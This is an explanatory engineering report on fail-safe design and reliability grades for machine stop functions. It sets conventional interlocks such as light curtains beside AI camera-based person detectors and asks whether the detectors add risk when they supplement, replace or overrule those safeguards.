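# AI safety functions that stop machines: fail-safe design, reliability and added risk

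## What does a safety function do, and why are conventional interlocks trusted?

A safety function is something a machine, vehicle or plant does to prevent or limit harm. Some safety functions hold a speed or a force below a limit. Many others stop something, for example by halting a robot when a person enters its cell, braking a car before a collision or shutting down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. For decades engineers have built safety functions mainly from conventional interlocks, which are safeguards with fixed, fully specified logic, such as a guard switch that cuts power when somebody opens a door. Some newer safety functions contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network that interprets images or other sensor signals. Whether such a part adds risk depends on what it is compared with, so this section starts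 with the interlock.

A robot arm might stand behind a fence with one open side, where operators fetch finished parts. A light curtain covers the opening, with one post emitting a row of infrared beams and a second post receiving them. When a person walks in and interrupts a beam, a safety controller, which is an industrial computer certified for such work, registers the change and applies its rule to stop the robot. Two contactors (heavy-duty relays) then disconnect the motors, and the arm comes to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these three steps detection, evaluation and reaction. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes the same chain as sensor, logic and actuator. Because the chain is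 divided this way, a manufacturer can certify a light curtain without knowing which machine it will guard, and the machine builder can then assess the whole chain from its parts.

The person's entry is a demand, a dangerous situation in which the safety function has to act. The function meets the demand by bringing the robot to its safe state, in which the hazard is under control. For this arm, the safe state is a standstill with the motors off. If the arm stops too late or not at all, that is a missed demand. An unnecessary stop, also called a spurious trip or a false activation, happens when there is no danger, for example because dust has settled on a lens.

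How late is too late follows from geometry. Under the standard ISO 13855, the minimum distance S between the curtain and the hazard is

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed of approach (1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person), T is the time from the broken beam to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before it breaks a beam. C equals 8(d − 14) millimetres, d being the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain detects. Suppose that T is half a second and d is 30. The curtain must then stand at least 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres from the robot's reach. Little of T goes on electronics: in the test cell that Ding and colleagues built, the curtain, the input module and the safety controller account for 30 to 61 milliseconds between them. Most of the rest is mechanics, and mechanics wear. If tired brakes add 0.2 seconds, a walking person gains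 320 millimetres, and a curtain that once stood in the right place now stands too close. For this reason Hauke and colleagues want a paper-cutting guillotine, their running example, to detect when its own movements take too long to stop.

### Why cutting the power is the classic fail-safe

In a well-built chain, the light curtain sends an "all clear" signal as long as every beam arrives, and the robot stops when that signal disappears. Contactors work on the same principle, with current through a coil holding the contacts closed against a spring. The current stops when a person breaks a beam, and also when a forklift cuts the cable, a connector shakes loose or the power supply fails. In every case the spring opens the contacts and the motors lose power. Such a safeguard is fail-safe, meaning that a fault in the safeguard itself brings the system to its safe state. The arm needs no energy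 or computation to stay in that state.

Data links can work in this way too. A watchdog timer triggers the stop if the receiver gets no fresh message within a set time. Ding and colleagues tried this with a walking robot and a wireless link. They broke the link in four ways, from switching off the access point to halting the safety controller, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This shows that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are far too few to establish a failure rate.

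Fail-safe design turns faults in the safeguard into unnecessary stops. Hauke and colleagues call a failure "safe" if the machine still ends up in its safe state, however inconvenient, and "dangerous" if it impairs the safety function. Only dangerous failures count towards the reliability grades in the standards, so a safeguard with an excellent grade may still halt production often.

Cutting the power does not suit every machine. A raised load may drop when its motor loses power, so a vertical axis also needs a mechanical brake, and a two-legged robot falls over without power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power at once, and the machine coasts or brakes to rest. In a category 1 stop, the drive slows the motor under power and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also slows the motor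 under control but leaves the power on, and the drive monitors that the motor stays still.

Choosing a stop category involves a trade-off between stopping quickly and relying on few components. A category 0 stop relies on very few, but a heavy spindle may keep turning for a long time. A category 1 stop can bring the spindle to rest sooner, provided that the drive works while the spindle slows. Designers guard against drive failure by monitoring the deceleration or by setting a time after which the power is cut regardless. After a category 2 stop, the motor still resists outside forces, so keeping the machine still depends on the control system working.

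### Emergency stops and protective stops

In machinery standards, an "emergency stop" is the stop triggered by the red button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on the subject, defines it as a function that a person starts with a single action. It must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine. The stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to consider its consequences before pressing the button.

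ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. This is because the button helps only if somebody recognises the danger in time and has the button within reach, which is not the case for a person with their back to a moving robot. Hauke and colleagues treat the emergency stop as a last resort for when guards have failed or somebody has defeated them.

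The stop in the robot cell was a protective stop, which a safeguard started automatically because a person had come too close. Ding and colleagues likewise treat the light curtain in their own cell as the primary protection and the button as a supplement, although both lead to the same stop command. According to Hauke and colleagues, a protective stop may belong to any of the three stop categories, but an emergency stop belongs to category 0 or 1 and so always ends with the power off.

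Most "automatic emergency stops" are protective stops in this vocabulary, as is a car's automatic emergency braking, because no one has to press anything. This classification affects how much evidence a designer must provide. If a camera-based stop is the only thing protecting a worker from a robot, it is the primary safeguard, not a supplement, even if it is called an emergency stop.

### Random faults, design faults and the second channel

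Random hardware faults occur in single components at unpredictable times, such as when a transistor burns out or the contacts of a contactor weld together. Engineers can estimate how often they occur from large numbers of similar parts. Systematic faults are in the design from the start, such as a programming error, an undersized valve or a specification that overlooks the cleaning mode. Every copy of the product has the same fault and fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, functional safety dealt mainly with random hardware failures as long as hardware did all the work, and its focus moved to systematic failures as software took over more safety functions. Statistics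 are of little help against systematic faults, so developers rely on careful specification, review, testing and documentation.

The usual defence against random faults is redundancy. Two contactors are wired in series in the robot's power supply, so if the contacts of one weld together, the other still disconnects the motors. But the robot then keeps running with only one working contactor and no sign of the fault. Redundancy therefore needs tests that detect the first failure before the second occurs. Diagnostic coverage measures how good these tests are. It is the rate of dangerous failures they detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine controls, classes coverage of 99% or more as high and anything under 60% as none.

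How often a safety function is tested matters as much as the coverage of the tests. A contactor that has welded shut shows no fault until it should open, so on a machine that never stops nobody would find out. For two-channel outputs with relays or contactors, Hauke and colleagues report a required test at least once a month at the highest grade and once a year at the grade below. A single channel with test equipment has less margin because its first dangerous failure disables the function. The rule for this design is a hundred tests for every demand on the function. At 25 tests per demand, the probability of failure rises by about 10%.

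A common-cause failure defeats redundancy by disabling both channels at once. Overvoltage in a shared supply, heat, dirt or a software error present in both channels can each cause one. Engineers model this with a factor β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that would also disable the other channel. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. With β at 2%, common causes alone contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With β at 10%, they contribute 10⁻⁷, so the pair is at most ten times better than one channel, however rarely the two fail independently. Hauke and colleagues regard 2% as tolerable and judge that the benefit of redundancy is almost gone at 10% or more.

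Hardly anyone can measure β, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist instead. It lists eight countermeasures worth 100 points in total, and a design needs at least 65. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, physically separating the signal paths earns 15, and training the designers earns 5. The score is only a rough estimate of how independent the channels are, and the same doubt about independence arises on a larger scale when a designer has two different safeguards vote on whether to stop the machine.

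### From failure rates to SIL and PL

Standards use two scales to grade how dependable a safety function must be. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and from IEC 62061, the standard derived from it for machinery. The Performance Level (PL) comes from ISO 13849-1 and runs from a to e. Both scales use the PFH, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

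| Grade | PFH | One dangerous failure in, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years of operation |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 and PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 and PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A low PFH does not earn the grade by itself. The designer must also show adequate measures against systematic faults, including faults in software.

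Designers using ISO 13849-1 find the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. On the paper-cutting guillotine, the function needs PL e because the blade can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it falls too fast to dodge.

PFH suits functions that face frequent demands. For functions needed at most once a year, such as many emergency shutdowns in process plants, IEC 61508 instead uses PFD, the average probability that the function fails on demand. PFD suits these functions because a valve may have been stuck for months by the time it is needed. For a single channel with no self-test, a constant dangerous failure rate λ and a full inspection every T hours, PFD is about λT/2. If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the channel is inspected once a year, PFD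 is about 0.0044, or roughly one missed demand in 230. Inspecting twice as often halves the PFD. Machinery usually faces more frequent demands, so ISO 13849-1 uses only PFH.

Reference values that Siemens published for an emergency stop with one of its safety controllers, quoted by Ding and colleagues, show how the grades are determined. The chain begins with a button, but the method is the same for a light curtain, except that the detection value would change.

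| Stage | Components | PFH (ISO 13849-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop device with two channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Controller (2.00 × 10⁻⁹), input module (1.00 × 10⁻⁹), output module (2.00 × 10⁻⁹) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors, stop category 0 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The values can be added because the function is lost if any one stage fails, and the probabilities are small enough for a plain sum to be accurate enough. (Ding and colleagues print the total as 7.35.) The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation or, across a thousand such machines, one every fifteen or sixteen years. Two thirds of the total comes from the electronics in the middle of the chain.

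The total lies just below 10⁻⁸, the lower edge of the band for PL e. On the general scale of IEC 61508, it would fall in the region of SIL 4. But Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, the new German edition of the handbook, explain that the machinery standards do not assume risks of that order, so the result counts as PL e. Under IEC 62061, the same equipment comes out at 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, which is SIL 3. Most of the difference comes from the contactors, which contribute 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, probably because the IEC 62061 calculation includes a cautious 10% for common causes. The two accepted methods differ by a factor of 1.7 on identical hardware, so the second decimal place is not reliable, although the grade is the same either way.

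The total PFH also depends on how the designer defines the safety function, as well as on the machine itself. Hauke and colleagues describe a guard door that stops five drives when it opens. Counting all five may push the total above the limit, although only two of them can hurt a person standing at that door. They recommend counting only those two, which is sound reasoning about risk.

### What the figures assume

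The reaction value of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ is the probability per hour that the contactors lose the ability to cut the power. The calculation assumes that a standstill is harmless and does not include what the machine does once the power is off. Ding and colleagues argue that the reaction stage in the Siemens example can achieve its grade because it consists of removing power.

A high performance level (PL) also doesn't protect people if the specification is wrong. A PL e light curtain reliably detects people, but it can't stop debris thrown out by the machine, which calls for a solid guard. Hauke and colleagues stress in the 2025 edition that safety-related controls reduce risk only if someone defined the safety function correctly at the start, and the 2023 version of ISO 13849-1 gives this point new emphasis. Users can also undermine the specification by defeating guards that get in the way of their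 work, often because the designer never considered how they would clear a jam.

Finally, the calculation depends on knowing how components fail. For each type of component, engineers list the possible faults, exclude those too improbable to matter and assign rates to the rest. They treat the rates as constant over the component's service life, which is not strictly true of parts that wear, and they neglect the chance of two unrelated faults occurring at the same moment. These simplifications are reasonable for a contactor or a door switch. Such devices have few ways to fail, engineers have decades of experience with those failures, and good design ensures that most of them stop the machine. This is the main reason for trusting an interlock, but interlocks can still fail. A hydraulic valve that stays in one position for too long collects fine dirt in its sealing gap and sticks. In a pneumatic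 valve, additives in the oil can make the seals swell until the valve resists moving. Hauke and colleagues recommend generous spring force and regular switching, for example at intervals of less than eight hours, so that the valve still moves when it is needed to protect someone.

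## What changes when a learned model decides when to stop?

A light curtain reacts to any object large enough to block a beam, whether an arm or a plank, which makes it unsuitable for some machines. The operator of a sliding table saw pushes wood towards the blade by hand, so a curtain in front of the blade would stop every cut. A curtain around a robot cell that receives its parts from automated vehicles would halt the cell at each delivery. A learned component can tell a hand from wood or a person from a pallet, so it can guard places where a light curtain would make the work impossible.

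Suppliers mainly promise fewer unnecessary stops. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering weekly, describes laser fences that halt production for a passing cart or a drop of water. For *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers*, Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026) surveyed the market and interviewed seven suppliers. They found that radar on construction machines responds to every object in its zone and often raises needless alarms. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should stop for people but keep working beside an automated vehicle, because they do not regard a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard.

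A camera can also cover situations that fixed logic leaves out. A guard switch detects that a gate is closed, but someone may still be inside the cell. Technický týdeník describes a worker who leaves a cell and locks the gate without noticing a colleague still inside. It also describes technicians who unscrew one half of a gate lock and fix it permanently to the other half, so that the machine runs with people behind the fence. A camera covering the cell would deal with both cases, provided its network recognises people.

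On saws, cameras give the safety system more time to react because they cover a larger area than capacitive sensors, the other technology in use, which react only when a hand is very close to the blade. The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation compared the two, and in Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* one of its managers reports that only the camera system kept the test specimens undamaged in every test. The institute is independent, but Altendorf makes the camera system and chose to publish the result.

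### What the certificates cover

The German manufacturer Altendorf launched its Hand Guard in May 2022 on one model of sliding table saw. Two cameras monitor the area around the blade, and a learned model searches their images for hands. When the model detects a hand in the danger zone, the saw drops the blade below the table. According to an Altendorf brochure, lowering and stopping the blade takes a quarter of a second.

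IFA (2024), the research institute of the German accident insurers, tested the saw's Hand Guard system with different skin colours, tattoos, dirt, lighting and hand positions. The saw passed its type examination, but IFA classed Hand Guard as an assistance system instead of a protective device because it uses AI. A protective device would need proof that it recognises every hand in every work situation, and IFA holds that nobody can prove this for machine learning. The saw therefore keeps the blade guard that the standard requires. The accident insurer for the wood and metal trades then certified the machine as a whole.

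According to Altendorf, Hand Guard had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, reach PL c, and detect hands with "appropriate" reliability. The speed requirement is demanding because a hand moving that fast covers half a metre in a quarter of a second. PL c was already required for sliding table saws. The reliability of hand detection is a separate condition, with criteria taken from work on autonomous and AI systems, so PL c probably does not measure how often the software overlooks a hand.

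Cameras on forklifts and construction machines mostly warn a driver. Linde Material Handling's *Reverse Assist Camera*, standard on the company's new counterbalanced trucks, distinguishes people from other obstacles, sounds an alarm and can also slow the truck. Linde's product page gives no SIL or PL for it. BG BAU, the accident insurer for the German construction industry, certified a comparable camera in March 2025 under two test principles, according to LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified*. The certificate covers the camera and its learned part, but as an assistance system. One of the principles, DGUV's *GS-BAU-70* (2022), states that such systems are not safety components under the EU's Machinery Directive. The other, *GS-BAU-71* (2023), builds on it.

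LUIS also sells a version of the camera with extra safety features. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* lists a safety controller, detection of dirt on the lens, an "alive check" and communication at ASIL-B, the second-lowest of four grades in the automotive standard ISO 26262. LUIS gives this grade for the communication but gives none for the detection of people. LUIS Technology's *Safe AI made possible* calls the architecture "certifiable", which does not mean that it has been certified. The sensor maker Sick sells a stereo camera with AI for mobile machines. Vollmuth's *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* lists tests of this camera for electromagnetic compatibility, vibration and shock, but these tests do not measure how reliably it detects people.

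The most ambitious certificate for robot cells belongs to NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine when its network detects a person in a critical zone. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had received SIL 1 under EN 61508, and Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. Neither reports whether the assessors measured how often the network misses a person, which greatly affects what the grade means. If the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour includes the network's misses and one person enters the zone every hour, the network may overlook at most one entry in 100,000. SIL 1 is unremarkable if the limit covers only the electronics and the conventional software around the network.

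Two products from 2026 reached higher grades with a simpler principle, which is to stop the robot for anything that comes too close. The sensors do not have to distinguish people from objects, but a cart can stop the robot too. The SR-1 from Sensory Robotics measures distances around a robot with light pulses, and Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports PL d and a PFH of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. The robot stops when "someone or something" comes too close, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*. An ultrasonic sensor called ADAR has SIL 2, PL d and a PFH below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to All About Industries.

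Standards do not forbid a sensor from making that decision. A specification for safety-related sensors, available from the British standards body BSI, explicitly covers telling people from other objects. The difficulty is in assessing the AI. KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), a joint position of German employers, employees, public authorities and accident insurers, warns that the established methods of functional safety cannot yet describe and evaluate every AI process.

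### From image to stop command

Most camera-based stop functions follow the same steps. The camera captures a frame, and a neural network searches it for people and scores each detection. Software compares the score with a threshold, often combining several frames, and an output then commands the stop.

A camera captures images in frames, so at 25 frames per second, a person who enters the picture just after one frame may not be recorded until up to 40 milliseconds later. Darkness, fog, heavy snow and a dirty lens all degrade the image, and no camera can record a person hidden behind a pallet. Gauthier and colleagues report start-up times of up to 30 seconds for some systems. *Implementation and Adoption of AI-Based Camera Systems for Pedestrian Detection* (Ung, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues, 2026) reports that some operators on construction sites drive off before the system is active. On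 some machines, a mirror partly blocked the monitored zone.

The network then converts the pixel values into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person". *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports that this took 40 milliseconds per frame on a factory robot with a small onboard computer. The network may miss a person or give the person's box the wrong label. Its processor can also have random hardware faults, like any other electronics.

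Each box carries a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such boxes contain a person only if the developers have checked this and corrected the scale. High scores can be plainly wrong. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on forest images without people, and some small objects on the forest floor received high scores as persons.

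Next, the software discards every box that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the value in the forest tests, it would discard a box around a person if the box scored 0.24. This step takes almost no time, but it affects how to read published test results. The near-field study reports a mean average precision of 100% at the usual standard of overlap between predicted and true boxes. This measure summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a working machine uses only one. At the threshold behind the study's table of results, the same network found only 92% of the bolts in the test images. Most of those images were also synthetic, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the network would perform on a real factory floor. Kurzidem and colleagues reject mean average precision as a safety measure because it can hide dangerous errors.

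Combining frames can compensate for missed detections or delay the stop, depending on the rule. If a network misses a person in a quarter of frames, independently from one frame to the next, a machine that stops at the first detection needs 1.3 frames on average. A machine that requires three detections in a row needs about 5.5. Designers accept the longer wait because single frames produce false detections. A camera at 25 frames per second delivers 90,000 frames an hour, so if every detection stopped the machine, even one false detection in 10,000 frames would cause nine unnecessary stops an hour. The choice of threshold and number of frames depends on the consequences of such stops.

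The stop command itself passes through conventional parts, which have the usual faults. The table adds up the worst-case delays for a camera at 25 frames per second, a network that needs 40 milliseconds and a function that needs up to nine frames to find a person. The distances use the ISO 13855 walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second.

| Step | Added delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
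| Waiting for the next frame | up to 40 ms | 64 mm |
| Network | 40 ms | 64 mm |
| Score and threshold | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Eight further frames | 320 ms | 512 mm |
| Total before the stop command | up to 400 ms | 640 mm |

Even if the camera in this example detects the person in the first frame, it can take 80 milliseconds, compared with 30 to 61 milliseconds for the light curtain and controller of Ding and colleagues. If the camera needs all nine frames, the monitored zone must begin 640 millimetres further from the robot to make up for the delay. This uses up much of the floor space that the designer hoped to save by removing the fence.

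### How many people detectors miss

The figure of nine frames comes from Kurzidem and colleagues, who recorded an indoor production area with three ceiling cameras and assembled a test set of 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. Their network missed 1,897 of these people, or 25%. They had deliberately looked for difficult scenes, with people behind objects, in unusual poses or fully covered, so this is not the miss rate of an ordinary working day. The frames also contain three people on average, and finding any one of them would be enough to stop the arm, so 25% is not the rate of missed stops.

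They then asked how many frames would bring the network within PL b, which is one grade below PL c and allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If each frame has an independent 0.25 chance of missing a person, the chance of missing that person in nine consecutive frames is 0.25⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. In theory, the detector would therefore meet the PL b limit in less than half a second.

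This result has two problems. The first, which the researchers themselves stress, is that the calculation requires independent frames, but consecutive frames of the same person are nearly identical. Their examples include a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person mostly hidden behind a box. A network that misses such a person in the first frame will probably do so in the ninth. Suppose that one worker in a thousand wears a suit that the network never recognises. The chance of a missed demand then cannot fall below one in a thousand, however many frames the software combines. The second problem is that the calculated probability applies to each entry of a person, while the limit for PL b applies to each hour. With ten entries an hour, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per entry becomes 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit.

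There is less evidence about products in use. BG BAU's *Kamerabasierte Personenerkennungsysteme Anforderungen*, which sets out the conditions for a subsidy, describes cameras suitable for construction sites as recognising people in every posture. But suppliers interviewed by Gauthier and colleagues said that a camera may fail to detect a person lying on the ground, can be uncertain in detecting crouching people, and may mistake cones or fire hydrants for people. Their account deserves some weight because suppliers know their products and have little reason to invent weaknesses. Gauthier and colleagues add that data sheets often omit the limits of detection and how developers trained the network, which leaves buyers unable to compare cameras.

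Ung and colleagues studied twelve machines with such cameras on construction sites in Quebec. People there praised the detection and credited the cameras with preventing collisions, but also reported missed pedestrians, false alarms and too many alerts. The study was qualitative and gave no rates.

### Failures that other sensors and software share

A network can fail to detect a crouching worker even when every component is working correctly. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function is not good enough for the situation. The PFH adds up component failures, so it does not include these missed detections.

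Conventional sensors have functional insufficiencies too. Tihay, Lamy and colleagues point out in *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons* that a laser scanner may not detect a person dressed in black. According to Gauthier and colleagues, radar has difficulty with people who move slowly, and a radio tag on a worker's chest may go undetected if the worker lies face down. IFA demands proof that a protective device recognises every hand in every situation. Taken literally, this would exclude a good deal of equipment without AI. Tihay and colleagues ask, more practically, for a precise description of the cases in which a device fails to detect people and for information about the remaining risks. Such a description is possible for a laser scanner because the cause of the failure is physical. Black cloth may reflect too little light, and an engineer can measure how much a given jacket reflects.

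A person detector reports a clear zone when its network finds nobody, so its output is the same whether the zone is empty or the network has missed someone. A light curtain, by contrast, reports a clear zone only when a signal arrives. Radar and laser scanners partly share the detector's weakness because they also depend on getting a signal back from the person. Ordinary diagnostics are of little use against missed detections. An alive check can reveal a frozen processor, and dirt detection can reveal a muddy lens, but a network that misses a person still delivers its results on time from a clean image.

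Hand Guard's start-up check is the closest thing these products have to a test of the learned part. The blade cannot start until the software has detected both of the operator's hands. IFA says the check is meant to establish whether the system can recognise those hands on that day. It should therefore catch a glove that the software does not recognise, but it cannot show whether the software will recognise a hand position that occurs only halfway through a cut. Some developers add runtime monitors, which check whether the network can be trusted at a given moment.

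Every copy of a network also has the same gaps, as with any systematic fault. The maker of the Blaxtair pedestrian detector says it has sold more than 25,000 units, according to Forkliftaction's *Jungheinrich to offer Arcure AI solution*. If clothing causes one unit to miss a person, it is likely to cause the same failure in other units running the same model. A second camera with the same network helps when something blocks the first camera's view, but both may miss a person because of their appearance. Duplicated conventional software has the same common-cause failure.

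### Failures that come from training

A light curtain can be specified in one line, such as "detect any opaque object of 30 millimetres or more", but nobody can write such a line for detecting a person. In the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data and the formula that scores a neural network's errors during training take the place of the specification. The requirement to stop for somebody who is kneeling, for example, is only implicit in whatever pictures of kneeling people the developers collected. Without explicit requirements, an assessor cannot check the behaviour point by point, and even the meaning of "safe enough" becomes vague.

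Developers can narrow the problem by defining the operating domain, the stated conditions for which they design and test the function. Kurzidem and colleagues listed lighting, dust, the layout of the hall and the speed at which people walk and move their limbs, and used the list to plan their data collection. They expect to add to it as testing reveals other conditions that matter. The list describes the surroundings, but what counts as a person still depends on the data.

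Conventional software can also have vague specifications, but when it makes a wrong decision, a developer can trace the decision through the code to the faulty rule. Testers can also check that their tests exercise each part of the code, and those parts correspond roughly to parts of the problem. A network has no identifiable part for crouching people. The Bureau of Indian Standards concludes that many established test methods, including some in the functional-safety standards, become inefficient or fail altogether for networks. A network's gaps are harder to declare than a laser scanner's because the manufacturer cannot derive them from physics or read them in the code, and has to discover them by trial.

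Some detection gaps come from the training pictures. Most public datasets for person detection show people standing or walking, and few include fire protection suits, so Kurzidem and colleagues expect trouble detecting people who are lying down, crouching or wearing such suits. Collecting pictures from the workplace helps, but it shifts the bias instead of removing it. Linde Material Handling optimised its camera for people in work clothes and protective clothing, which is sensible for a warehouse but doesn't show how well the camera detects a visitor in a long coat. Adding more pictures of everyday scenes can even do harm, because developers who keep adjusting a model to common cases may make it worse at rare and critical ones.

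Uneven detection matters most when it follows differences that workers cannot easily change, such as skin colour, rather than something they can take off, such as a black jacket. A camera that looks for hands could detect some skin colours less reliably than others, so IFA's tests with different skin colours and tattoos were important. IFA's published summary says that the saw passed but gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it detected all hands equally well. Altendorf promises detection only for "suitable" gloves.

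The workplace may also change after the tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards uses the term "data drift" when inputs in operation differ from those in training, for instance because of the season, the lighting or a replacement sensor. If a plant issues new overalls, a light curtain works as before, but a person detector receives images of clothing it was not tested on. Some drift also affects conventional devices. In one example from the technical report, a machine now runs faster than it did when the developers set the safe distance, which would make a light curtain unsafe too. People may also deliberately create deceptive inputs, which can mislead a network even when its software has no fault and often work against other networks as well.

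Retraining the network with pictures of missing cases to close one gap can open others. In conventional safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different risks separate so that they can test each one alone. Training data do not allow this separation, because pictures of crouching workers change the same parameters that the network uses to recognise everyone else. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that data added against one risk can affect existing measures against another. The forest study found such a side effect in tests on 4,400 images without people. Retraining greatly reduced false detections in several detectors, but one that had produced none before retraining produced a few afterwards.

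The forest images show unnecessary detections, but a change that caused missed detections would be more dangerous. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) announces that machines delivered since August 2025 have an expanded AI database that reduces unintended activations. Fewer false alarms are a benefit because operators may otherwise switch the system off, which the same update lets them do temporarily for certain jobs. But software that reacts less readily to wood could also react less readily to an unusual hand, and Altendorf gives no figures for missed hands before and after the change. According to IFA, the software does not learn while the saw is in use, so its behaviour changes only when the manufacturer changes it. After each change, the tests that the old version passed have to be run again.

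## Is the AI added to a conventional safeguard, replacing it or able to overrule it?

Whether the AI adds risk depends on what would protect people without it, and on whether it replaces or can overrule other safeguards. For example, a camera system that misses one person in a hundred could prevent most collisions with people the driver has not noticed if it were added to an excavator with no other safeguard. The same system would probably make a robot cell more dangerous if it replaced a light curtain.

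An AI function may be the only technical safeguard, as on the excavator. It may be added to a conventional safeguard so that it can only cause further stops, as with Altendorf's Hand Guard, where the saw keeps its blade guard. It may replace a conventional safeguard, for example when a builder installs a camera instead of a fence and a light curtain. Or it may be able to overrule one, for example when a light curtain detects an object but the robot keeps running because a model classifies the object as a pallet rather than a person.

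An AI safeguard should be compared with what the builder would otherwise have installed. This may differ from what was there before, and a new machine has no earlier safeguard. If a fence was feasible and the builder chose a camera to save floor space, the camera has replaced the fence, even though no fence was removed. A light curtain is impractical on a sliding table saw, so a camera there does not replace one.

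The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. In the text printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, usage level A1 is for AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function and affects it only indirectly. This includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An AI that can only add stops may qualify for level C, but one that replaces or overrules a light curtain can hardly qualify, because its failure leaves a person unprotected.

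### Counting the harm

The expected harm per hour, H, has two parts:

H = d × m × h + u × s

Here d is the number of demands per hour, m the chance that the safeguards miss a demand, h the average harm when they do, u the number of unnecessary stops per hour, and s the average harm from such a stop. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derive a fuller version of this sum for shutdown systems with two channels (separate routes to the safe state). They stress that a low demand rate reduces only the harm from missed demands. A function needed once in ten years can still stop the plant unnecessarily every week. They also count the second channel's unnecessary activations as an added risk, which the designer accepts in return for fewer missed demands.

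A hypothetical example shows how much the arrangement matters. A light curtain misses 1 demand in 10,000 and an AI camera misses 1 in 100. We assume for now that the two miss independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed demand | Misses per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera alone | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Curtain alone | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Camera added to the curtain | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 |
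| Camera able to overrule the curtain | 1 − (0.9999 × 0.99) | 10,099 |

The camera alone leaves 10,000 misses per million, a hundred times as many as the curtain alone. Adding the camera to the curtain makes misses a hundred times rarer than with the curtain alone. If the camera can overrule the curtain, misses are about 101 times as frequent as with the curtain alone, which is slightly worse than using only the camera. This is because the robot then stops only if both detect the person, so the curtain can still miss people but can no longer catch anyone the camera has missed. A better curtain would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave the camera's 10,000 misses per million.

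The comparison should also include unnecessary stops. If one person a day enters the cell, adding the camera prevents one missed demand in about 10,000 days, or nearly 28 years. If the camera also causes one unnecessary stop a day, it causes about 10,000 in that time. Adding it therefore reduces the expected harm only if a missed demand is more than about 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. That is easy to believe for a robot arm that comes to rest without touching anyone, but it needs to be justified for a vehicle that brakes hard in traffic.

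### When both safeguards miss the same person

The figure of one in a million came from multiplying two miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(curtain misses) × P(camera misses, given that the curtain has missed)

If the camera misses half of the people the curtain misses, 50 misses per million remain, a twofold reduction instead of a hundredfold one. If it misses all of them, the original 100 remain.

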